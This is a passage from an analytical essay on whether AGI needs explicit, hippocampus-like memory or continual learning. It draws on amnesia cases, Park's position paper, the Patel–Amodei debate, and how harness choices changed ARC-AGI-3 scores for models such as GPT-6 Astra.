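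H.M.'s IQ is good evidence that a person can reason well for an hour without being able to remember much of it afterwards. If intelligence is what an IQ test measures, it doesn't require the ability to form lasting explicit memories. But his dependence on other people is equally good evidence that running one's own life does require that ability. His test results are therefore weak evidence that a system without it could meet a definition of AGI that covers most human work, since hardly any job consists of unrelated hour-long puzzles.

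H.M. had also spent 27 years learning before the operation. He could still speak English and do arithmetic because he had already learned them, so his case can't show that anyone could become intelligent without lasting memory. It does show that a person can keep much of their intelligence after losing the ability to add to it. The comparison with a language model still holds, because the model also did its learning before its weights were fixed.

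H.M. got better at tracing with practice over several days, but a bare model wouldn't improve from one session to the next. Because he could still learn skills, his case doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without any lasting learning. However, a model's context can hold a novel, while H.M. could hold only a few digits in short-term memory.

Younger patients help with the problem of earlier learning. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three people whose hippocampus had been damaged early in life, one of them at birth. They couldn't reliably remember the events of the day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all three had attended mainstream schools and learned to speak, read and write, and their factual knowledge was low average to average. So people can acquire a good deal of general knowledge with very poor episodic memory. They must still have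 stored that knowledge somewhere, and a likely place is the cortex around the hippocampus, part of which H.M. had lost.

### The hippocampus as the cornerstone of AGI

In *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, Park (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from this kind of evidence. Park, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, defines AGI as a human-level ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across all cognitive tasks.

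In people, explicit memory depends on the hippocampus, which can store an event after a single experience, using a small set of neurons, and later recover the whole event from a fragment. Implicit learning depends on other parts of the brain. It is slow and driven by error, needs many repetitions, and produces automatic responses. Park thinks language model training is clearly implicit, because it makes tiny corrections to a vast number of weights in response to prediction errors. But people rely on explicit memory for complex reasoning, planning, imagining the future and knowing what they know. Park concludes that language models can't fully achieve these abilities by implicit learning alone, and that AGI needs an artificial equivalent of the hippocampus.

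Park specifies what this equivalent would have to do. It converts the model's current internal state, a long list of numbers E, into a sparse code S, in which nearly every entry is zero. A table P links each active entry to the content it stands for, so that the original can be rebuilt:

PᵀS ≈ E

A second table, A, records which entries have been active together. Suppose the manager's correction activates entries 3, 17 and 42 out of 10,000. The module immediately strengthens the links between those three and weakens their links to inactive entries, which is how it forgets. No prediction error is involved. On Tuesday the manager's name activates only entry 3, and the module computes

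S(retrieved) = σ(A S(partial))

where σ keeps only the strongest entries. The links stored in A bring back 17 and 42, and P turns the completed code into a state the model can use. A search for similar text might have missed the connection between the hiring plan and April. This module could find it because the manager and the date once occurred together. It also needs to give similar events clearly different codes, or it would confuse one budget meeting with another.

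The design is attractive, but the argument that AGI requires it has several gaps. Park cites H.M. as causal evidence that higher cognition depends on hippocampal memory. Patients with hippocampal damage do often have trouble imagining future events, which supports Park on that ability. But H.M.'s IQ didn't fall, which suggests that reasoning doesn't depend on hippocampal memory. Park can reply that H.M. reasoned with semantic memories from before 1953, and that semantic memory is explicit too. But a model's weights could then count as its semantic memory, as complementary learning systems theory proposes. According to this theory, the brain combines a fast learning system, the hippocampus, with a slow one, the cortex, and a neural network resembles the cortex.

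Park rejects the comparison because models trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A", struggle to combine facts they know separately, and lose old knowledge when developers train them on new material. These are real differences from human knowledge. But Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who documented the failure to reverse facts, also found that models could reverse a fact when the original statement was in the context. The weakness therefore affects facts learned in training more than facts supplied in use, and Park says little about learning from context. A model can use a new fact in its context after one exposure, without changing its weights, which is much of what Park wants from explicit memory. Astra's quick mastery of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain as slow habit formation. However, the context has limited space and its contents don't last.

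Park's own demonstrations, a handful of failures by ChatGPT-5, are weaker still. The model added up 108 ones and got 120, and it said that the sun rises in the west after reading about a hypothetical reversal of the Earth's rotation. Other models may not make these mistakes, but Park counts the failures as support for the thesis and wouldn't count successes against it, because a company could have trained on similar examples. Park does offer a fairer test, in which developers would train a model without any multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply large numbers. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory.

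Park objects that retrieval works like a static hard drive. It doesn't reorganise what it holds, the system has to choose what to save at the moment of exposure, and the model has no information about what is stored until something from the store appears in its context. Current products already address part of this. ChatGPT keeps past conversations and selects what to use from them later, and a background process revises old entries. Anthropic's tool shows Claude a list of its files before it starts work, which gives it at least a rough guide to what is stored. Park's objection about sight and sound is stronger, because a device that had to describe everything its camera recorded in text, file it and search it could hardly react in time.

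Park accepts that the computation matters, not the biological material. But if an artificial hippocampus can work without neurons, another mechanism might work without sparse codes, provided it also stores an event at once, recovers it from a partial cue and revises it later. The evidence from patients is good reason to think a system needs those abilities for long and varied work. It doesn't show that they must come from a module like Park's, or that good enough notes could never provide them.

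## Whether the model or the whole system is the candidate

If good notes can serve as memory, anyone judging a claim to AGI has to decide whether the candidate is the model alone or the whole system, including the notes and the harness. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are the best evidence of how much this choice matters, because the same model scored 62.7 per cent in one harness and 99.9 per cent in another.

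### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so someone who forgets a rule from level 2 will struggle on level 5.

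Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, and keeps another 55 for its annual competition.

*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public whom ARC Prize paid to play games they had never seen. Most games had ten or more players. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two people finished each one. On the public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

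The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions, h, among the people who completed it. If the AI needs a actions, its score for that level is roughly

(h/a)²

If the median person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count more, so the sixth has six times the weight of the first. An AI that beats the human median on a level can score slightly more than 100 per cent there, which makes up for a slow level. Its score for a whole game can't exceed 100 per cent.

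A score near 100 therefore means finishing nearly every level about as efficiently as the median person who completed it. The average tester did worse than this, because each level's median leaves out the people who got stuck on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a player needs but not how much computing it uses. Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

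### What the first harness threw away

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the harness. Sol produces private reasoning before each move, and the harness deleted that reasoning as soon as the model had moved. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans that had led to those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest part.

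OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the private reasoning, and the other compacted a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

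### Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games in September. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

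| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
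| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The adapter gave a higher score at a lower cost at every reasoning-effort setting. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness but hardly any in the adapter. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra in the adapter with reasoning switched off still beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness by 34 points. At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra needed an average of 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

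Oddly, Astra did better in the standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through more of the problem in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

Constantin also corrected a comparison that spread after the launch, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still about eight times Sol's score. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, but ARC Prize ran these two tests itself.

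The September results don't show which of the adapter's two features mattered more, because ARC Prize introduced them together. OpenAI had added them one at a time in July and reported an improvement after each, but it published a score only for the two combined. In the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent with the adapter. If Astra produced no hidden reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to preserve, and the gain would have come from compaction or some other difference in how much of the conversation each harness keeps.

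Astra also had a form of memory in the standard harness, where it scored 62.7 per cent: it wrote itself dense notes, in its own algebraic shorthand, about where the controls were and which changes to make in which order. The 37-point gap therefore measures the difference between two ways of carrying information forward, not the full benefit of doing so. A model that saw only the current grid on each turn would presumably score much lower than 62.7 per cent.

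ARC Prize reports no change to Astra's weights in either harness, so the learning apparently happened in the context. But the games are short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. The benchmark doesn't check whether a player remembers a game the next day, so a system could score 100 per cent even if it forgot each game as soon as the game ended.

### The December results

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, 81.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72 per cent. That score evidently used an adapter, since the scores listed for the other two models match their adapter results.

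The harness affects which model comes first as well as how well each one does. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness and trails it by 2 with an adapter. The adapter adds about 17 points to Fable's score, 30 to GPT-6.2's and 48 to Argon's, so adding a fixed number of points to a model's standard score does not give its score with the adapter.

### Harnesses from other groups

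A harness can also greatly raise an older model's score, at least on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to AVO, an agent system that its researchers had first used to speed up software for graphics chips. AVO has persistent memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that can intervene when progress stalls. NVIDIA reports that Opus 5's score rose from a "30% model baseline" to 100 per cent, which meant completing all 183 levels of the 25 public games.

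Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99 per cent with two Claude models and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing any weights.

Both sets of results call for some caution. According to its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, ARC Prize doesn't normally verify scores on the public games, and Zeng and colleagues state that it hasn't verified theirs. NVIDIA reported its own result, which is also on the public games. Schema's 99 per cent combines scores from two models. Claude Opus 4.8 played every game, Claude Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus scored below 80, and the researchers kept the higher score for each.

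NVIDIA's baseline may come from different games. The Decoder gives Opus 5's official score as 30.2 per cent and describes it as four times the previous record, which fits Sol's 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set. If NVIDIA used that official score as its 30 per cent baseline, part of the 70-point improvement is due to easier games.

Karten's *Continual Harness* makes a more controlled comparison between two harnesses that both update the agent's skills during play. Both used the same model and the same connection to the public games. One scored 20.54 per cent and cost $774, and the other scored 8.25 per cent and cost $5,674. These scores are low by the standards of late 2026, but the difference between them is easier to attribute to the harness than the difference in NVIDIA's comparison.

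Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, explains most clearly where the learning takes place. His competition entry ran an open-weight model for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. While playing, the agents recorded confirmed rules, reusable scripts and rejected hypotheses in files that persisted across contexts. The entry reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, although Frieder trained no weights on the test games. He attributes the score to many design and training choices, which is a reason to doubt that credit can be divided neatly between model and harness.

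### Reasons to judge the model

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it kept harness-assisted scores off its official leaderboard, mainly because people can build their own intelligence into a harness. To demonstrate this, it released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human solutions.

In a less extreme example, researchers built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of a fourth game, but on a fifth the model scored 0 with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* report treats this as clear evidence that such harnesses don't carry over to new games, which seems too strong, because the harness wasn't built around the fourth game either. Still, a harness that helps on only one of two new games is a poor sign of general ability.

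The intelligence can also come from another model. Bedi (2026) reports that an agent running Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 96.42 on the public games after learning from manuals written by GPT-5.6. Playing a game very well after learning it from a manual doesn't show that the player could have discovered the rules. On a benchmark that measures discovery, much of the credit for this score belongs to GPT-5.6.

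The other argument for judging the model is that it makes scores easier to compare. If each company uses its own harness, a difference in scores may come from how well the harnesses were engineered rather than from the models. Using a common harness removes that uncertainty, and it suits a developer who wants to know whether replacing one model with another will improve an existing product.

However, testing every model in the same harness can still favour some over others. Someone has to decide what the model sees on each turn, and deleting its reasoning after every move is as much a design decision as keeping it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that deletes this reasoning favours models trained to work without it.

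The human baseline is another reason not to treat the standard harness as the fair test. ARC Prize's testers had no scratchpad or code interpreter, but they kept their train of thought from one move to the next. In that respect, Astra's situation is closer to theirs with the adapter than with the standard harness.

### Reasons to judge the system

One reason to treat the whole system as the candidate is that people use the whole system. An employer who wants the accounts done has no reason to care whether the start date of the financial year came from the model's weights or from a file. People also rely on tools, as Otto relies on his notebook, and we don't generally consider an accountant less capable for using a spreadsheet.

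It matters who made the tool and for what purpose. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it execute its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize regards the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had nothing similar. That is a fair reason for caution in comparing Astra with people. But no engineer had worked out the maze in advance, so the tools are evidence of Astra's ability in a way that a replay of human solutions would not be.

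The line between model and harness also moves. The *ARC-AGI-3* report predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside the companies' own products. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers used with GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1. If OpenAI moved compaction to its own servers and sold the result as "the model", the same calculations would run in the same order, but anyone who judged only the model would have to change their verdict.

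For these reasons the whole system is the better candidate, provided its designers finish it before they know which tasks it will face. Chollet's rule about general settings comes close to this condition, and private games help enforce it. The Provider Adapter meets the condition fairly well, because it uses features that OpenAI built for ordinary products. AVO meets it only partly, because NVIDIA used the same underlying agent for chip software and for the games but changed the tools that connected it to each task. The harness that replays human solutions plainly does not meet it.

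ARC Prize now reports both scores, using the standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. It still gives the standard harness a special status because it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which Astra can't yet do reliably. Whether this counts against Astra depends on why it fails. Being unable to write adequate notes would be a real weakness in a system meant to work for months, but the harness itself handicaps Astra by discarding its reasoning after every move.

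ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI even after the 99.9 per cent score. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, none of which is true of a new employee's job. ARC Prize is therefore right to treat the result as progress on one part of its definition.

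Achievements are also harder to add together if the whole system is the candidate. The AGI Society warned against crediting Astra with a proof that a different OpenAI model produced, and the same caution applies to one model in several harnesses. Suppose a company uses one harness for games, another for bookkeeping and a third for laboratory research, all with the same weights. If an engineer chooses the harness for each job, there are three specialised systems, and none of them has shown the range of all three. If the product recognises the job and configures itself for it, it is a single system and can be credited with all three kinds of work. If engineers have to keep rewriting the tools and instructions as the work changes, they are doing part of the adapting.

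## Whether AGI requires continual learning

Many researchers think an AGI would have to adapt to new work without help from engineers for as long as people use it. This ability is usually called continual learning. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, describe it as learning from a continuous stream of data, adapting to what is new while preserving what the model already knows. Some people say language models can't do this and others say they already do, but the two groups often disagree about what counts as the learner and where it has to store what it learns.

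### Four ways to learn after training

Suppose a language model handles a company's invoices. One supplier often sends the same bill twice under different numbers, and the office manager points this out.

Learning within one context would last only until the session ended, but a note saved by the harness would carry the warning into later sessions. The developer could also train a new model each month on records of many customers' sessions. The next model would be better at spotting duplicate bills everywhere, though it might not have learned anything about this supplier. The model's weights could also change during the work, so that the next day it would catch the duplicates with nothing about them in its context.

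According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), classic work on continual learning assumed that a system learns before deployment, stores what it learns in its weights, and changes those weights by gradient-based training on data that someone has collected. The survey drops all three assumptions and also covers saved memories and libraries of reusable skills. It still excludes some of what a model does in use. Extra reasoning about one question can improve the answer, but it usually leaves the system as it was, and the survey treats persistence as the important difference. By that standard, the invoice model hasn't learned continually if it remembers the warning only until the session ends.

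### A learner that never settles

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) mathematically defines an agent that never stops learning. As in Legg and Hutter's work, an agent is a rule, λ, that takes the whole history so far, h, and returns a probability for each possible action. The paper compares the agent with a chosen set of other agents, called a basis. For a neural network, each member of the basis could be the network with one particular setting of its weights.

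The basis "generates" the agent if, after every history that can occur, some member of the basis would act exactly as the agent does:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

Here σ (sigma) is the learning rule, which picks a member of the basis for each history. In a network that trains as it works, σ picks the current weights. The agent "reaches" the basis if, after some history, it behaves like a single member from then on, whatever happens next. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates but that never reaches it, so the agent never settles permanently into any of the fixed behaviours in the basis.

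Their simplest example is a program that moves around a small grid. The grid has ten hidden versions with different walls and rewards, and at each step there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the version changes without warning. The program keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each square. After every move it corrects one of them:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (what the move suggests − old estimate)

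If α (alpha) stays at 0.1, each correction removes a tenth of the remaining error, and about 12 per cent of the original error is left after twenty corrections. If α has shrunk to 0.001, 98 per cent is left. Abel and colleagues found that a program that kept learning, with α fixed at 0.1, earned more reward on average over 250 runs than one that let α shrink towards zero.

Whether an agent is a continual learner depends on the basis. The table gives the result for the four kinds of learning under two choices of basis. In the first, each member has fixed weights but can read any context and any notes. In the second, each member's notes are fixed too.

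| Kind of learning | What changes | Continual learner if the basis fixes only the weights? | Continual learner if the basis fixes weights and notes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one context | The context, until the session ends | No | No |
| Through notes | Files outside the model | No | Yes, while new notes keep changing its behaviour |
| Monthly retraining | The weights of the next release | Yes, if the developer counts as part of the system and never stops | Yes, on the same condition |
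| Weights that change in use | The model's own weights | Yes, unless the changes die away | Yes, unless the changes die away |

If each member of the basis instead replies only to the latest message, even a bare chatbot counts as a continual learner, because its reply to "yes" will always depend on the question before it. Abel and colleagues prove that infinitely many bases can generate any given agent, but argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice because limits on memory and computing power restrict what designers can build.

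The definition also doesn't require the agent to improve its behaviour or retain what it learned earlier. It therefore can't settle whether AGI needs continual learning, but it does show that anyone who says it does has to specify what must keep changing.

### The argument from learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the best-known case that AGI requires continual learning. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten on these tasks and found no lasting way to improve them. His human editors, by contrast, had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what his audience liked and improving how they worked.

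A later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), supplies the definition of AGI that his argument needs: a system that could completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Doing such a job well depends on skills that people can learn only on the job, and written instructions can't convey most of these skills. A system that can learn from its employer only through text in its context will therefore fall short in most jobs, so it isn't AGI.

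The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, summarises Patel as saying that continual learning is "both necessary and unsolved". These are separate claims, since solving the problem wouldn't show that AGI had required the solution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that the problem might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

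### How much text can convey

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. However good the instructions get, no student will manage it. Patel had a similar problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, Claude Code would often undo an improvement that had taken hard work to find, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

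The comparison is convincing for saxophones but less so for language models, because the students in it are all beginners, whereas a model has already been trained. The model is more like a professional saxophonist replacing a sick colleague, who can play the concert from marked-up sheet music because the marks only have to convey what is specific to that band.

A harness can also store examples instead of instructions. Patel noticed that when he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were good. He complained that it lost this understanding when the session ended. A harness could keep fifty of his rewritten paragraphs, with the originals, and load them in every session. Examples can convey a preference that he couldn't put into words. Nathan Lambert argues similarly on Interconnects, calling Patel's difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning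 problem". Lambert expected better context management in 2026, and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

In a February 2026 episode of Patel's podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei defended learning in context. He said a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context and start work. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself acts as an external memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei answered that Patel was conceding the point about programming, since everything the engineer had to learn on the job was there to read. Both seem right, but they leave open how much of the knowledge in other jobs exists in a form that a model can read.

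Patel's test case was a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes. Amodei thinks an AI could do that job by studying the earlier interviews, the audience's reactions and the history of edits, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. This is plausible for video editing, because the history of edits contains many examples of what Patel likes. It would work less well for a nurse or a negotiator, who leave few records of what they tried and why it failed.

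The amount a model can learn in context is also limited. Amodei describes learning in context as a slightly weaker and shorter-lived form of human learning on the job, and thinks a million tokens can hold days or weeks of it. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 67 hours to read a million words. Someone who read full-time for six months, or about 1,040 hours, would read 15.6 million words, or roughly 20 million tokens. Most of that wouldn't be worth keeping, so good notes could be far shorter. But an editor also watches and listens, which would take many more tokens than reading for the same time. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem that involves training on longer material and finding room for the stored calculations on the chips. Patel replied that context lengths had hardly grown in two years, and that people found models got worse at using very long ones.

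### What broad training leaves to learn

A model has less to learn on the job if it already has most of the skills. Amodei thinks that broad training together with learning in context "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". He wasn't sure, and allowed that there might be gaps. In the same interview, he said that AI wasn't basically at AGI yet. Anthropic was working on continual learning anyway, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two. Anthropic, which he runs, sells models without continual learning, though its customers would presumably pay more for models that had it.

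Patel's December essay uses the industry's spending as evidence against this view. AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close. When Patel raised this with Amodei, Amodei answered that the aim isn't to cover every skill. He expects practice on many different tasks to help models generalise to new ones, as training on broader text did. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad sample of the web and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices it hadn't seen before.

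He also compares a model's training to something between human evolution and human learning, which would explain why a model needs so much more text than a child does. On this view, the inefficient stage ends before the model is used, and its efficiency should be judged by how it learns in context.

Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once to use a browser and give that skill to every copy. But he objects that most jobs also need skills specific to one workplace. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel's reply is that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a worker makes a hundred such small judgments every day. He argues that human workers are valuable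 because nobody has to build a training programme for each of these judgments.

Whether a frozen model could do the biologist's work depends on how well it handles an unfamiliar task after a few examples and some feedback. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, nine months after Patel's essay, favour Amodei's view, since the model worked out how to play games it had never seen by trying them. Those games take minutes, though, and Patel is more concerned with what a worker can do after six months.

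The grid world in Abel and colleagues' example illustrates this disagreement. A program that had learned all ten versions in advance, and only had to recognise from its last few moves which one it was in, would do better than the program that keeps relearning. Amodei expects most workplaces to be like the ten versions, variations on what the model saw in training, while Patel expects many to be like an eleventh version, with walls where the program has never seen them.

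### Frequent retraining

If variations that the model wasn't trained on keep coming up at work, the developer could train a new model on them every month. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog post, argues that this would produce very strong programming agents but wouldn't automate whole jobs. The monthly training would improve the model's general understanding of the world but not its grasp of the present situation, which exists only in the context.

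A monthly update to the invoice model would arrive weeks too late to stop the company paying this supplier twice, and a lesson about one supplier is useless to the thousands of other companies that share the same weights. These are good reasons to think retraining isn't enough by itself. But the post doesn't consider combining retraining with notes, which could store facts about this supplier while retraining improves the general skill of spotting duplicate bills.

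A reader commenting on Patel's December essay goes further and suggests treating all the copies together as the learner. Tens of thousands of copies could report which skills they lack, and the collective could build practice tasks, retrain the model and send out the improved version. It might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn faster. Suppose a person who studies ten slides a day needs 200 slides, or 20 days, to learn to recognise macrophages. The collective would need 200,000 slides, but 20,000 copies working at the same rate would get through them in a day.

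If only one laboratory prepares its slides in a particular way, however, a single copy working there would need 20,000 days, or about 55 years, to see 200,000 of them. The comment acknowledges a similar limit for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Retraining can therefore replace individual learning for skills that many workplaces share, but the model still has to learn rare skills from a few cases.

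Bell and colleagues give three reasons why large models still need continual learning: to stay up to date, to specialise without the cost of very long contexts, and to let many models combine and recombine as tasks change. They note that fully retraining a model the size of GPT-4.5 probably costs tens of millions of dollars. These reasons mostly concern cost and convenience. They are good reasons for companies to want continual learning, but a system that achieved the same results by expensive retraining would be just as general.

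### Learning what nobody knows yet

David Silver and Richard Sutton, known for their work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), want agents to keep learning for a different reason. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human writing can't take AI beyond what humans already know. A model trained on human thought 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and one trained 1,000 years ago in religious terms. People got beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that learn from one long stream of experience, as people do, and pursue goals over months or years. Their examples include a health assistant that follows someone's sleep and diet for months, and a scientific agent that looks for new materials.

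This is an argument about superhuman ability, which many definitions of AGI don't require. Silver and Sutton also require that information carry across the whole stream and improve later behaviour, but not that the weights change. In a footnote, they say that adaptation may happen "by any means", and they give both updated weights and learning in context as examples.

Their evidence comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This shows how much a system can gain from trial and error, but a developer can provide a lot of that experience before release. Amodei says Anthropic already trains its models this way after they have learned from text.

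Sutton has since given a more general reason why learning can't end at release. He and Khurram Javed, a former student, founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* sets out their "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. For example, a delivery driver can't learn every future road closure in advance, but can learn today's. This seems correct, and it is a strong argument against a system that never takes in anything new. However, a system could store today's road closures in a file without changing its weights. To show that the weights must change, Sutton and Javed would need cases in which a skill that notes can't convey goes out of date.

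Mathematical results from autumn 2026 bear on whether a system has to keep learning to make discoveries. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, over ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. These systems went beyond existing human knowledge.

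What the proofs imply about continual learning depends on whether the systems' weights changed while they worked. We can't tell from the proofs, since a proof reads the same however the system found it. If the weights stayed fixed, the results are strong evidence that a model can make major discoveries without changing them. If a system trained itself on its failed attempts, the results support the view that hard discoveries need learning during the work. VentureBeat also mentions combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old student solved with her own AI pipeline on a laptop. The weights were probably fixed in her case, because a laptop can't retrain a leading model.

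Even if every system had fixed weights, mathematics would be an unusually favourable case. A system can write down each result it establishes, use a proof checker to find out immediately whether a step is valid, and rely on a theorem staying true once it is proved. Mathematics is like programming in this way, and Patel already accepts that in programming the written record largely substitutes for continual learning. People also still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. The proofs are therefore strong evidence that a system can be brilliant without learning continually, but much weaker evidence that it could hold down an ordinary job that way.

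### People as learners rather than finished AGIs

For some people, learning is part of what AGI means, whether or not it improves performance. Before the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that the model was "clearly" generally intelligent but still lacked something important. Windows Central reported that one thing he found missing was continuous learning from what the model encountered after deployment, "which is something that to me feels like AGI". This is an impression rather than an argument, but it shows that a company with an incentive to praise its product regarded the gap as serious. It is compatible with Brockman's view a year later that storing memories in the weights is a detail, since Altman didn't say where the model should store what it learns.

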